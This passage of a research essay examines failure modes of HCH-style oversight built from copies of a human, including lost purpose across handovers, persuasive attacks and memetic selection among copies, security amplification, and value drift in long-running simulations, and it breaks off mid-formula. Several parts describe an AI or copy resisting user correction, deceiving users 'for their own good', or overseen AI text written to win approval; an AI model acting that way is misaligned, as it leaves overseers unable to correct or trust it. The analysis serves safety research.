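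The strong model's result may make delegation look more reliable than it is. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to transmit a message as accurately as possible, as many telephone experiments do, may make the content look more stable than it would otherwise be. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and suggests that such collapses happen when the stages transform the content or the model is weak. A tree of copies transforms the content at every level, because a copy that splits a question has to write new ones.

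### People who each see one piece of a task

Ought tested whether a group of real people can solve a problem when each member sees only a small part of it. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online experiments with 7–10 participants each, about 50 hours of work in total, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Ought called the experiments exploratory and did not present them as substantial evidence for or against the approach.

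Ought (2020) later ran a quantitative experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Other participants each judged one step of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if they judged every step valid.

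The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Participants who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time, about as good as guessing. With one layer of evidence, accuracy was 65%, and with two layers it was 69%. So depth can help as well as hurt, because a deeper argument gives the judges more evidence. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and under another rule, accuracy with two layers was only 55%. They also say the results don't show whether two layers are better than one.

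One mistake involved a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, but this was clear only from remarks across the review, not from any short quotation. Under one rule, the method wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Copy B in the YouTube example is in the same position as these judges, because it cannot tell from a message what the author left out.

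### Passing down the full context

The obvious remedy is to show every copy the original question. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps language models on mathematics problems when the work is split into four stages. On one set of competition problems, Google's gemma-3-12B scored 15.0% when each stage saw only the previous stage's message, and 55.5% when each stage also saw the original problem. The same model scored 79.5% when it worked through each problem in one go, so sharing the original problem recovered most of the accuracy lost by splitting the work, but not all of it.

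Much of the drop in performance came from what the messages left out. In a three-stage version, the first stage had to list the numerical quantities and the question. When the researchers told it also to keep "every relationship stated between them", hiding the original problem lowered performance by 7.0 percentage points instead of 36.5. The instruction reduced the drop for all nine models they tried on these problems. Copy A also left out a relationship in the YouTube example, when it passed on the number of views but not how views related to revenue.

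In a pipeline where one message lost a lot of information, showing the problem to the stage after that message recovered 23.5 of a possible 25 points for gemma-3-12B. Showing it only to the stage before made accuracy slightly worse. A copy near the top that understands the purpose perfectly therefore doesn't protect the copies below it if it writes a poor message.

A mathematics problem fits into a paragraph, and Bu and colleagues found that including it typically added only 17% to the text the models read. The background to a real oversight question might include the work of thousands of copies, more than anyone could read in a day. A summary may not be enough, since showing the models half of each problem recovered almost nothing. Pointers let a copy open the documents it needs, but only if it knows which ones they are. Giving every copy the full context also exposes it to any persuasive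 text an earlier copy wrote.

Ought proposes a command that lets a copy inspect the whole tree of questions and answers, including the questions above its own. A copy that doesn't know which unit its answer should use could look up what the answer is for. But no single copy can read a large tree, so a copy has to delegate the inspection, and Ought expects this to be hard for the same reasons that solving any complex problem in small pieces is hard.

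### Asking back

A copy could also ask its parent what a question is for. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, assistants answer such a question if they are confident and pass it further up if they are unsure. This works well when a copy notices that something is unclear, but copy B doesn't notice because "increase the number of views" is a clear request.

Questions sent back up the chain also pass through the same unreliable handovers. If only the original can settle a question from the hundredth layer, the question needs a hundred handovers to reach the original, and the answer needs another hundred to return. If each handover preserves 99% of the meaning, 13% would survive the round trip. A direct line to the original would avoid this, but one person can't answer questions from a billion copies, so copies along the way that feel confident enough to reply would have to answer most of them.

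Doubt does little to help a copy that has nobody better informed to ask. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied language models that debated answers with each other or reviewed their own work on mathematics and science questions. It separates deciding whether to trust an earlier answer from producing a better one after rejecting it. When models rejected an earlier answer, they failed to correct it in 53–94% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

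### Reliability amplification

Majority votes are meant to correct the ordinary mistakes that remain. If the mistakes are independent, a vote raises 80% accuracy to about 90% with three copies and 94% with five, and the gain is larger over a whole chain. When ten steps must all be right, the chain succeeds 11% of the time with one copy per step, 33% with a vote of three at each step, and 55% with a vote of five.

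However, five copies that receive the instruction "increase the number of views" can all vote for an excellent way to do it and still confirm the wrong aim. To protect the purpose, copies that still know why they are asking a subquestion have to vote on its wording. These votes are harder to count than votes on a number, because five copies will write five different sentences and someone has to judge which ones mean the same thing.

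Copies of one person also share many mistakes. Suppose half of the 20% error rate comes from questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way. Those questions make up 10% of the total, so no number of votes can raise accuracy above 90%, and ten steps in a row succeed at most 35% of the time. Varying the wording or the starting state would make some of these mistakes independent, but it would not help when a reason seems so obvious to Hugh that no version of him thinks to write it down.

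## Persuasive messages that spread between copies

A chain of copies can lose the purpose of a question without any copy changing its mind, but a message can also change the mind of the copy that reads it. That copy then writes messages of its own. If those affect their readers the same way, one unlucky argument could alter the conduct of a large part of the tree of copies.

In weak HCH, a copy can pass on a persuasive argument in the questions it asks, which up to ten helpers will read, or in its answer, which only the copy that asked will read. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a strong HCH in which copies can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Anything stored there could reach copies that have no connection with the work it came from.

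Nobody has observed this in copies of a person, so the case for it rests on arguments and small calculations.

### Inputs that make a group "go insane"

Well-meaning agents can behave badly as a group. Besides the YouTube case, Zhu describes an input, such as a "weirdly compelling argument", that makes the agents behave unpredictably or work against the operator's wishes. Corrigibility would not prevent this, because a corrigible agent that goes insane doesn't stay corrigible.

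In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes this problem from random failures. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If that happened to one copy of him, the others could outvote it. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that consistently makes an agent stop cooperating. Voting would not stop an attack, because ten copies of him who read the same clever argument for sabotage would all become saboteurs.

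Rare bad days would still matter in a large tree. cousin_it's ten-level tree uses 1.1 billion copies for a day each, so about 1,100 of them, or one in a million, would have a bad day in every run, and each could write something persuasive. Attacks could also come from outside the tree, because a tree that oversees an AI has to read what that AI writes, and the AI may have learned to write whatever gets approval.

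An attack can change a copy's beliefs or its values. It might convince a copy of Hugh that sabotage serves what he has always cared about, or make him stop caring about the people the project was meant to help. Either way, the system as a whole may stop pursuing what the original Hugh wanted.

### Terrible conclusions by approved steps

In Zhu's example, an assistant accidentally turns his operator into a suicide bomber without using a compelling trick. The danger comes from what Zhu calls free variables, the points where the operator would accept more than one way of continuing. If a line of reasoning has 20 such points with two acceptable options at each, it has about a million possible paths. If one path in 100,000 ends in a terrible conclusion, about ten do, and the operator would approve of every step along them. An assistant who chose at random would almost never take one of these paths,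 but a process that tried many and kept the most striking conclusion might well find one.

In a shorter example from Christiano, a copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions sound innocent, but the description may be wrong, and the plan that scores best by it could include preventing the user from correcting it. Christiano thinks "being sensible" is not enough to avoid this, and the human must also understand which kinds of optimization make a system resist correction.

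Zhu compares this assistant with a very capable human one and adds that Christiano's agenda does not aim to prevent this class of bad outcomes. That is a fair limit for the agenda, but it leaves the problem in place for someone who wants to use the tree as an overseer. An employer whose adviser has talked him into something drastic can ask a friend who thinks differently, while the copy at the top of the tree can only ask other copies of himself, who would probably accept the same steps. Zhu also writes that an operator should expect the assistant to reason in ways he approves of, but should not expect it to reach the same conclusions he would. Much of the protection therefore has to come from approval of the steps.

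Zhu's other reply relies on the operator's rationality. He suggests that some people may have passed a threshold beyond which they end up with only correct beliefs if they think for a long time without adversarial pressure. This is hard to test, since nobody has thought for thousands of years, and careful people who have thought about ethics all their lives still disagree. Avoiding pressure would also be hard, because it could arise in a tree without anyone intending it if convincing messages spread further than true ones.

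### How far a fault travels

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when faults near the bottom of cousin_it's tree would matter at the top. Suppose each copy goes wrong by itself with probability *p* = one in a million and writes its mistaken conviction into its answer. Suppose the copy that reads the answer adopts the conviction, and so passes it up in turn, with probability *q*. A fault that starts *k* levels below the top then reaches the top with probability *q*ᵏ. There are 10ᵏ copies on that level, so the expected number of faults that reach the top is

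*p* × [1 + 10*q* + (10*q*)² + … + (10*q*)⁹].

| Chance *q* that a reader adopts the fault | 10*q* | Expected faults reaching the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.4 |

Raising *q* from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the expected number of faults more than a million times larger. The threshold is *q* = 1/10, because each level has ten times as many copies as the one above it and so produces ten times as many faults. If fewer than one fault in ten survives each handover, the lower levels contribute less than the upper ones and adding more levels makes almost no difference, but above that rate most of the faults that reach the top come from the lowest levels. At *q* = 0.2, each extra level doubles the total, and the expected number of faults at the top of a twenty-level tree is about one. If each copy could ask 100 questions, the threshold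 would fall to 1/100.

Some runs would have several faults at the top and others none, so an expected number of 2.4 does not mean that every run fails. If being misled by several helpers makes a copy no more likely to pass the fault on than being misled by one, the top copy goes wrong in about 88% of runs.

The formula covers only faults that move up, but a persuaded copy may also pass its new conviction down by putting it into all ten of its questions. If each helper adopts the conviction with probability *q*, the copy persuades 10*q* helpers on average, so the threshold for *q* is again 1/10.

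The calculation assumes that no copy notices a fault and warns the others, that retelling doesn't change how convincing a fault is, and that each reader decides independently. The last assumption is doubtful for copies of one person, because an argument that convinces one Hugh is likely to convince the next. If one faulty message in a hundred convinces every Hugh who reads it and the other 99 convince none, the first reader of a fault still adopts it only 1% of the time on average. But 1% of the 1,111 faults in the tree, or about 11, would reach the top, compared with about 0.000001 for independent readers with *q* = 0.01. A test that measured only the average chance of persuading a copy would therefore miss most of the danger.

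### Selection among ideas

In the example with identical readers, the faults that reach the top are the ones that convince everybody. Nobody picked them for being convincing; the others failed to spread. Biological evolution works in a similar way, since variants differ and some leave more copies than others. When this happens to ideas rather than genes, it is called *memetic selection*.

Some critics of HCH expect memetic selection in any very large tree. A copy near the bottom might ignore its question, reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and then give an argument. If the argument is compelling, the copies that read it will pass it up the tree even if it is wrong. This can happen without any copy being dishonest. People tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers sound more convincing, so they may be passed further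 than candid ones.

Part of Hubinger's case for HCH is that all the optimization should come from the humans, whom designers can control, and none from memetic selection. But controlling how each human behaves does not automatically give designers control over which messages survive. A designer could choose a careful person, train him well, and still not know what a billion copies of him would end up repeating.

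Christiano also lists this danger. He writes that a group applies selection pressure to the patterns of behaviour that spread through it, and that these patterns might become powerful agents in their own right, with no wish to be corrected. He thought the problem could probably be solved, but found it complicated and confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

It is less clear that a tree without shared memory can select strongly for persuasive messages. Each copy disappears after it answers, and an idea that only moves up gets at most nine handovers. If every copy passed on only the most persuasive of its ten answers, nine handovers would give the top copy the most persuasive answer out of a billion. But copies rarely ask for ten answers to the same question. Hugh needs all three lemmas to prove his theorem, and a persuasive essay can't replace any of them. Answers are more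 likely to compete when a copy has to reduce ten long reports to a page and keeps whatever struck it most.

Filtering can only find the most persuasive message that some copy has already written. Messages can become gradually more persuasive only if they are copied many times, and accurately enough to preserve small improvements. When language models pass a text along a chain, they rewrite it towards their own habits, which would probably spoil an argument that depends on precise wording. Nine handovers also allow few rounds of improvement.

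However, an idea can go through far more than nine handovers if copies ask their questions one at a time. A copy that has read its first helper's answer can put an idea from it into the second question, and the second helper can pass the idea to all the copies below it. The same can happen at every level, so in principle one idea could pass through all 1.1 billion copies, one after another. Designers could prevent this by making each copy write all ten questions before it reads any answers, but then no copy could base a question on an earlier answer.

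Shared memory makes selection for persuasive messages much easier. Suppose 1,000 copies read each stored page, and one reader in 500 is impressed enough to write another like it. Each page then leads to two more on average, although 99.8% of readers resist it. *Strong HCH* needs some such memory to accumulate knowledge that no single copy has time to learn. That memory would let the tree get from no calculus to general relativity, but it would also let persuasive texts persist.

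A comparison with biology gives another reason to worry about shared memory. According to *Social capital paradoxes*, ideas that people pass to their children are more likely to be good for the people who hold them, or at least for their genes, than ideas that spread between unrelated people. For example, a religion that passes through families spreads further if it encourages them to have many children. An idea in a shared memory, by contrast, can spread without doing its readers any good. Messages within a branch are not safe either. A copy gets ten helpers whether its convictions are wise or terrible, so an idea can spread down the branch without benefiting anyone.

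Messages would be less likely to spread just because they are persuasive if copies could check the claims in them. A copy that can verify a proof or look at the result of an experiment can reject a false claim, however well argued. But copies can't check in this way whether a risk to other people is acceptable, and such questions are a large part of why designers want human judgement.

### Answers that reproduce themselves

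The most extreme persuasive message would make every reader repeat it word for word. cousin_it describes such a message, a "universal answer", under Christiano's post on HCH, and objects that the definition of HCH allows a machine that gives this answer to every question, even if no copy ever invented it.

Suppose Hugh always consults the machine before he answers, and the machine gives the universal answer, U. Hugh reads U and also answers U, so the machine has predicted him perfectly, which is all the definition requires. But a machine that gives sensible answers may predict him perfectly too, because a Hugh who reads sensible answers never sees U. Both machines fit the definition with the same Hugh, so nothing about his character determines which one we get. In the bad case, each copy repeats U because the copy below it did, and there is no first copy that started it.

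Christiano accepted the objection for trees in which the questions never end, and would not count on a method "magically finding the answer". Other commenters suggested rules that could exclude some of the bad solutions. Richard Kennaway proposed that Hugh only ask questions smaller than the one he received. Vaniver added that each question could carry a record of the questions above it, so that a copy would notice a loop.

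If every line of questions eventually reaches a copy that answers without help, the answers at each level determine those on the level above, from the bottom to the top. cousin_it's ten-level tree has this property because the copies on the bottom level have nobody to ask. U can then appear only if some copy writes it, which answers the objection in its original form. A copy could still invent U, and the threshold calculation suggests how much damage that might do. A true universal answer has *q* = 1, so it would reach the top from any level.

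cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation would find the right solution. In a comment on the same post, Rafael Harth describes building HCHᴾ in stages. The predictor P first learns to predict the human alone, and each later stage builds on the one before. Starting with the unaided human keeps U out at the beginning. If P began to answer U at a later stage, however, the people who consulted it would read U and answer U as well. Their recorded answers would then confirm P's prediction, and the developers would see no error to correct.

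### Making a group harder to attack than its members

Voting among copies fails against an attack because all the copies read the same text. *Security amplification* is the attempt to combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano hopes to do this by splitting questions into smaller ones until no copy reads anything complicated enough to be an attack.

He measures complexity by imagining that someone asks him to pick a question at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that he picks question Q, then the complexity of Q is

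*k*(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so unlikely questions are complex. Suppose that the simplest attack on one person has complexity *k*ᴬ, and that copies can split any question into parts that are all simpler than this. No copy would then read an attack, and anyone who wanted to subvert the group would need a message more complex than *k*ᴬ. Designers could repeat the process with a group made of groups, until the simplest attack was too complex for anyone to find.

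This only works if splitting a question makes it simpler. In Christiano's definition, half of the random picks come from choosing a random question and then taking one of its subquestions. If each question has ten subquestions, the probability of picking a given subquestion is therefore at least one twentieth of the combined probability of all the questions that could lead to it. The subquestion is simpler than the original question if the original's probability is less than a twentieth of that total. "When did this happen?" would qualify, because it could come from questions about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or many other things. A copy that reads it cannot guess the original question. Christiano says this definition is surely not the right one and offers it only as a start.

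The requirement conflicts with the obvious remedy for loss of purpose, which is to show every copy the original question. Security amplification works by withholding this kind of context. Designers can compromise, but more protection against one danger will often mean less against the other.

Small questions also make testing easier. A person who thinks of a new question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On that guess, a small team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed person. He would feel unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and he doesn't know where between those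 numbers attacks would begin. His estimates are intuitions and aren't based on an actual search.

Even if testers tried 100 million random questions and found no attack, some risk would remain. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million questions were attacks, but at that rate a tree of 1.1 billion copies could still run into about 33. Designers can avoid this sampling risk by allowing only questions from a fixed list and testing every one. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* recommends a discussion by William Saunders, who calls a human working under such a limit a *low-bandwidth overseer*. The copy can pass a long document to others without reading it, but can only look at tiny pieces itself. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of seven or eight words. cousin_it's copies, who can read for a whole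 day, are high-bandwidth overseers.

With a short enough list, developers would not need to simulate Hugh at all. As Christiano notes, they could record his response to every entry and run the tree from the resulting table, which no message could change. But the tree as a whole could still work through a harmful argument piece by piece and act on its conclusion, even though no copy had read the whole argument. Limits on what each copy sees may also make such an argument harder to catch, because no copy sees enough of it to recognise it.

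### The price in ability

People can't use some of their skills when a task is split into small pieces. Christiano discusses Wei Dai's example of translation. A person who has learned French can translate a sentence when she sees all of it, but she can't write down everything she knows about how to do it. If each copy sees only a word or two, most of her skill is lost. Christiano proposes to split the task anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the system might lose its French entirely and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, which can respond only to the billion most common questions.

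This is acceptable only if enough impoverished copies, given time, could together still do any kind of thinking. If so, they could make up for lost skills by learning from books or asking human translators. Christiano admits that the books and translators could also contain or pass on attacks. The hope is that this approach would at least separate the problem of attacks from the problem of training the system.

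The loss may affect safety as well as ability. Wei Dai worries that people know what a request means, and how to help someone without taking control away from them, in the same way they know a language. They can use this knowledge when they see a whole situation, but can't spell it out as rules for fragments. A copy that sees only two words of a request can't notice that the request is ambiguous, so the tree would tend to take it literally, as copy B did with YouTube's views. A plan may also be manipulative in a way that only someone who reads all of it can see, so the limits that keep copies from being persuaded by it may also keep them from objecting to it.

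Christiano expects that progress in theory could help. If people worked out an explicit set of basic steps from which all good reasoning can be built, the copies could follow those steps without depending on skills they can't explain. Assuming amplification works well at all, he gives about a 50% chance that it will use an understood core like this, and about 50% that it will use a messy one learned from humans. With an explicit core, the tree would rely less on Hugh's judgement and more on the theory, so an error in the theory could do the damage that a persuaded Hugh would otherwise do.

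Designers could also apply the strict limits only where attacks seem most likely. Copies might read text from the supervised AI in tiny pieces but each other's messages in full. This would preserve more of Hugh's judgement and let him recognise patterns across several reports. But if the copies that handled the pieces reassembled a persuasive argument in their answers, the copies above them would read it without protection.

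## Change within a single simulated mind

A copy's values can also change because it has been running for a long time, even without any message from another copy. A copy in weak HCH may have only a day to work, but copies in strong HCH keep their memories and could work for years. An earlier proposal by Christiano gives a simulated person unlimited time.

### A hypothetical person with an unlimited computer

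*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to specify a precise goal for an AI without writing down what people value. In indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, designers describe a process for working out what is valuable, and the AI aims at whatever that process would conclude.

1. Developers put a person in a box, record what goes in and what comes out, and define H as the simplest model that fits the record.
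2. They define T, an idealised computer with no limit on memory or running time. A specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do.
3. They imagine H using T. This hypothetical person can run any program, create companions, think about ethics for centuries, and simulate the AI itself.
4. In the end the process outputs one number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

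The person may examine the AI's conduct before choosing the number, so the number can depend on what the AI does. For example, they could reserve high numbers for an AI that replaces itself with a better one. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum thread about the scheme, Christiano later wrote that the box was never really necessary. He thought the other idea, finding out what a person values by seeing what they would do in a favourable environment, was probably more important.

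Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the simulation's result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute. We can still know that this number is very large, and Christiano hoped that an AI could similarly know that torturing people would lower the simulation's result.

He didn't consider the scheme an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause terrible consequences. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, his post presenting the idea on the forum LessWrong, he added that you wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. Defining them precisely let people raise concrete objections, and it let those who feared an imminent catastrophe leave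 the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

A reply on the same forum, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objected that this approach formalises how to hand the work to a group of simulated people but not how they would do it. The AI would therefore pursue whatever those people ended up valuing, however they had changed. If the simulation exists only as a definition, no one can check on it after the first hundred years and stop it.

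### Isolation and strange surroundings

A commenter on Christiano's post imagined that someone kidnaps you, puts you in a box and tells you to spend the rest of your life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. You might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation of your brain would feel the same. Entertainment might distract you or change your values, and if answering would end the simulation, you might think mostly about your approaching death.

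Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would not be stuck in a bare box. Early on, they would build an extremely pleasant place to work and create a community from copies of themselves or emulations of other people.

This removes the loneliness, but another commenter thought it far too hard for one person, who would first have to create these companions and organise a productive society that does not drift, all while keeping their own values steady. Small early choices could also have large effects, because the surroundings a person designs for themselves will influence what they build next. They might start with an attractive companion, end with a machine that stimulates their pleasure centres, and never answer the question they were given.

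The builders of a simulation also have to decide which bodily experiences to include, and over hundreds of subjective years that decision could change the simulated person's conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but knowing what hunger is like is also part of why people care about those who have nothing to eat. The builders must also decide how long to run the simulation, which could change the person's conclusions too. The post allows that the person's moral views might eventually settle, in which case the exact length would matter less.

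### Knowing that one is a simulation

Christiano himself described a change that keeping the simulated person comfortable would not prevent. Someone who wakes up next to an apparently infinite computer will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical. He expected this to change his own views about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals.

A simulated person who doesn't know he is simulated might think that simulated people matter much less than real ones. He might change his mind when he discovers that he and everyone he knows are simulated, and that the people outside are strangers he can't meet. This change need not be corruption, since he has learned something true and his new view might be right, but the people outside were counting on him to care about them.

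Part of the risk comes from selfishness. If a person's values are partly about their own welfare, a faithful copy will care about its own welfare and not the original's. One commenter on the 2012 post worried that the simulated people would eventually notice this and direct the AI to value them instead of biological humans. The same discussion compares the scheme to a trade. The AI has power over our world, but its only goal is a high number. The simulated people determine that number and can't directly influence our world, so they give the AI a high number in return for making our world good. If they stop caring about our world, they can ask for something else.

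A copy in HCH has less power over the outcome but faces the same discovery. A copy whose original had thought about this beforehand and agreed to it would probably take it better than one that first finds out while working.

### Editing oneself, and losing other people

A person with T could also edit their own mind. They might start by removing boredom, which seems harmless and would help with the work. But boredom may be part of what makes people drop a bad line of thought, and nobody knows how to remove such a trait without affecting other traits. The first edit would also slightly change the person who decides on the second. A cautious person could try every edit on a separate copy and let the unedited original decide whether to keep it, though the original may not understand what the improved copy tells them.

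Other people also keep a person's moral views stable. A man may be honest partly because he wants his friends' respect, or hold a political opinion partly because he would lose standing if he dropped it. If he spends centuries alone, those pressures disappear, and it is unclear which of his views would survive. A community of his copies would bring back some social pressure, but from people who share his blind spots and might compete for status in ways he never had to in his original life.

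Designers could try to avoid value drift by extrapolating only from the principles a person appeals to when reflecting, leaving out traits such as boredom and vanity. They would then need a theory of which parts of a mind count as moral reasoning. Christiano's scheme doesn't need such a theory because it uses the whole person, including their weaknesses.

### Can the simulated people solve the problem themselves?

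Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how to define human values, objects that people in the ideal environment could get "very twisted" in ways no one can yet predict, and that social pressures among them could also become harmful. He concludes that this kind of process cannot be the definition of human values, because we already know ways it could fail.

Another participant in the exchange replied that the simulated people can know all this too. They could quarantine some members of their group, watch them from outside, and correct what goes wrong. This would prevent any failure that we can anticipate and that someone could fix by noticing it.

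Armstrong calls this an almost fully general counterargument, since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, but didn't trust idealised versions of other people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Including many different people would help, but would make bad social dynamics more likely. He advises working on the problems of values now, while we still agree with the people doing the work, and leaving technical problems to the simulated people.

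The quarantine reply works best against sudden and obvious changes. If one group goes mad while another watches, the second group can step in. But if both groups slowly become more callous, neither has a fixed point to compare itself with, unless someone has kept the original person's answers or a saved copy of the original.

### Will the copies do what they are asked?

A copy could keep the original's values perfectly and still neglect its task, because the original cares more about other things. In a public question session in 2021, someone asked Christiano about this problem in HCH. A copy with huge resources that receives a trivial question may think a different answer would do the world more good than a direct one. The more capable the system, the more good the copy gives up by simply answering. Rational, altruistic people might be the most tempted to give a different answer, and they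 are the people designers would want to copy. Such a copy might even deceive its users for their own good, and the users could have trouble telling this apart from malice.

Christiano mostly did not think this was a major issue. The human in his proposals is a real process, more like a group of contractors who discuss hard cases with each other and with the people running the project. The developers collect data on the kinds of questions that matter, so they don't have to guess how the contractors would behave in a new situation. He added that the contractors make few value judgements, and that most of their errors would not add up to large-scale pursuit of a goal. He was more concerned that a model's highly optimised outputs could lead the contractors to behave badly.

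The questioner was not fully convinced, and replied that when people can answer in free text, every decision is an implicit value judgement.

Christiano's answer is reasonable for contractors, who have managers and go home in the evening, but it is less reassuring for emulations. A copy that runs for a thousand subjective days has nobody from outside to discuss hard cases with, unless the designers provide someone, and its situation really is new. A copy that runs for one day has a different grievance, because it spends its entire existence on the question about transit fares.

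### People closer to real ones

Christiano has since moved away from the lone person with an infinite computer. He worried, among other things, that the 2012 version relies on hypothetical humans very unlike real ones, and that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In a later version, the AI predicts what people living in the real world under its protection would say. Each person can pass the decision to a slightly later one, who has had more time to think. Ideally, these people would be indistinguishable from real ones, so nobody would conclude from their surroundings that they must be one of the humans defining the AI's goal.

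This approach addresses isolation and the knowledge of being simulated, and it keeps friends, meals and work in place. But a critic asked how one would get the simulated person's opinion about what people today should do, since that person is entirely occupied with their own life. One could copy the person into a virtual room and explain the situation, but the copy would then know that it isn't in the real world.

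Christiano answered that each person should only have to say what they want for their own future. But he conceded that if people in one possible future realise that something in their past was a mistake, they may not want to report it, because the AI might then choose a different path and they would never exist. Selfishness can therefore still distort what people report, even when they live ordinary lives.

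### One copy for 1,000 days, or 1,000 copies for a day

If changes build up over time, the simplest remedy is to replace each copy early with a fresh one, as Shulman describes. Suppose a task takes 1,000 days of thinking, and a copy has a 0.1% chance each day of a lasting change in its values (an invented figure).

If a simulated mind's values have a 0.1% chance of changing each day, a single copy that does all 1,000 days of work has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% chance of having changed values by the last day, when it writes its answer. On average, it spends about 37% of its days with changed values. The advantage of using one copy is that it can spend months learning a subject, and it remembers which approaches it tried and why it abandoned them.

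With 1,000 copies that work for a day each, one copy changes on average, and the chance that at least one does is the same 63%. But the copy that writes the final answer has only a 0.1% chance of having changed, and a changed copy can affect the others only through its messages. The drawback is that the copies can also pass on what they learn only through messages. If each leaves one page of notes, which takes two minutes to read, the 301st copy needs a whole ten-hour day to read the notes of the 300 before it, so later copies must rely on summaries.

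Runs of intermediate length are also possible. The table assumes that the copies work one after another and that each handover preserves 99% of the purpose, as in the earlier calculation.

| Length of each run | Copies | Chance that the last copy changes during its run | Purpose left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 10 days | 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 100 days | 10 | 9.5% | 91% |
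| 1,000 days | 1 | 63% | 100% |

On these figures, 100 days looks like the best compromise. Arranging the copies in a tree would make short runs work much better, since 1,000 copies fit on four levels and no copy is more than three handovers from the top. But the task would have to split into parts, and the copy at the top would still have only a day to understand what the other 999 found.

The daily risk is unlikely to be constant. Resentment and mental illness might take years to develop, in which case runs of a few months would be safer than the table suggests. But the shock of learning that one is a simulation comes on the first day, and restarting the simulation repeats it. Designers could let a copy get over the news, check that it still cares about people outside the simulation, save its state, and start all later copies from there.

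### Going back to a saved state

Saved states also let designers undo a change by restoring an earlier copy. Suppose they save a copy every evening and notice on day 400 that the simulated mind has stopped caring about privacy. If it changed once and stayed that way, they can find the day it changed by testing the copy from day 200, then the one from day 100 or 300, depending on the result, and so on. This takes at most nine tests. No employer could do the same with a human employee. If the change was gradual, there is no single day to find, and the designers would have to decide how much change is too much.

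Restoring an emulation to an earlier saved state loses the work it has done since then. The designers can keep its notes from that work, but the notes may contain whatever changed it. An exact emulation that restarts from the same state and has the same experiences will also change in the same way, so the designers have to alter something.

They could instead run several copies side by side and take a majority vote. If the copies change independently and changed copies agree with each other, a vote of three reduces the chance of a changed verdict from 9.5% to 2.5% after 100 days. After 1,000 days it raises the chance from 63% to 69%, because most of the copies have changed by then. If the copies have changed in different directions, their disagreement is at least a warning.

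A fresh copy of the original could also review the conclusions of a long-running copy. The fresh copy has the right values, but only one day to judge 1,000 days of work. It may reject a conclusion because it has not understood the reasoning, or accept one because the arguments that changed the long-running copy have changed it as well.

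## Drift when the simulated human is a trained model

Restarting an exact emulation of Hugh restores his values, because each fresh copy starts from his own saved state. A trained model only imitates Hugh and has no such state to return to. Developers who use distillation also train the next model on answers that the current one helped to write, so the next model can learn the current one's small mistakes about Hugh.

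### Errors over rounds of distillation

The loss appeared even in the toy experiments of 2018, where Christiano and colleagues report that the distilled model, X, was always less accurate than the group it was learning to imitate. Those tasks had a natural check on errors, because the splitting program could look up basic facts, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, and always got the right answer. The weight a privacy risk deserves can't be looked up this way, because the only reference for it is Hugh.

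Hugh stays involved in their scheme. H′, the model that takes his place, learns throughout from the real Hugh's decisions, so it is never a copy of an earlier copy. But X, the model that answers the subquestions, can still cause drift. Suppose Hugh asks X how badly a transit plan would affect riders' privacy, and X makes the effect sound slightly smaller than Hugh would have judged it. Hugh weighs the answers as he always does and approves the plan, and X then learns from that approval. Christiano and colleagues also expect X to take over more of the work as it improves, including choosing subquestions and helping to weigh the answers, which depends on Hugh's values.

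How far the errors build up depends on how much fresh material Hugh supplies. Suppose each distillation loses 1% of the weight that Hugh gives to privacy (an invented figure). If each model learns only from the one before, 37% of the weight is left after 100 rounds, just as in a chain of 100 handovers. Now suppose that a share *f* of the training examples comes directly from Hugh, and that the model learns the average of what it sees. If Hugh's own weight is 1 and *w*ₙ is the weight after *n* rounds, then

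*w*ₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × [(1 − *f*) × *w*ₙ + *f*],

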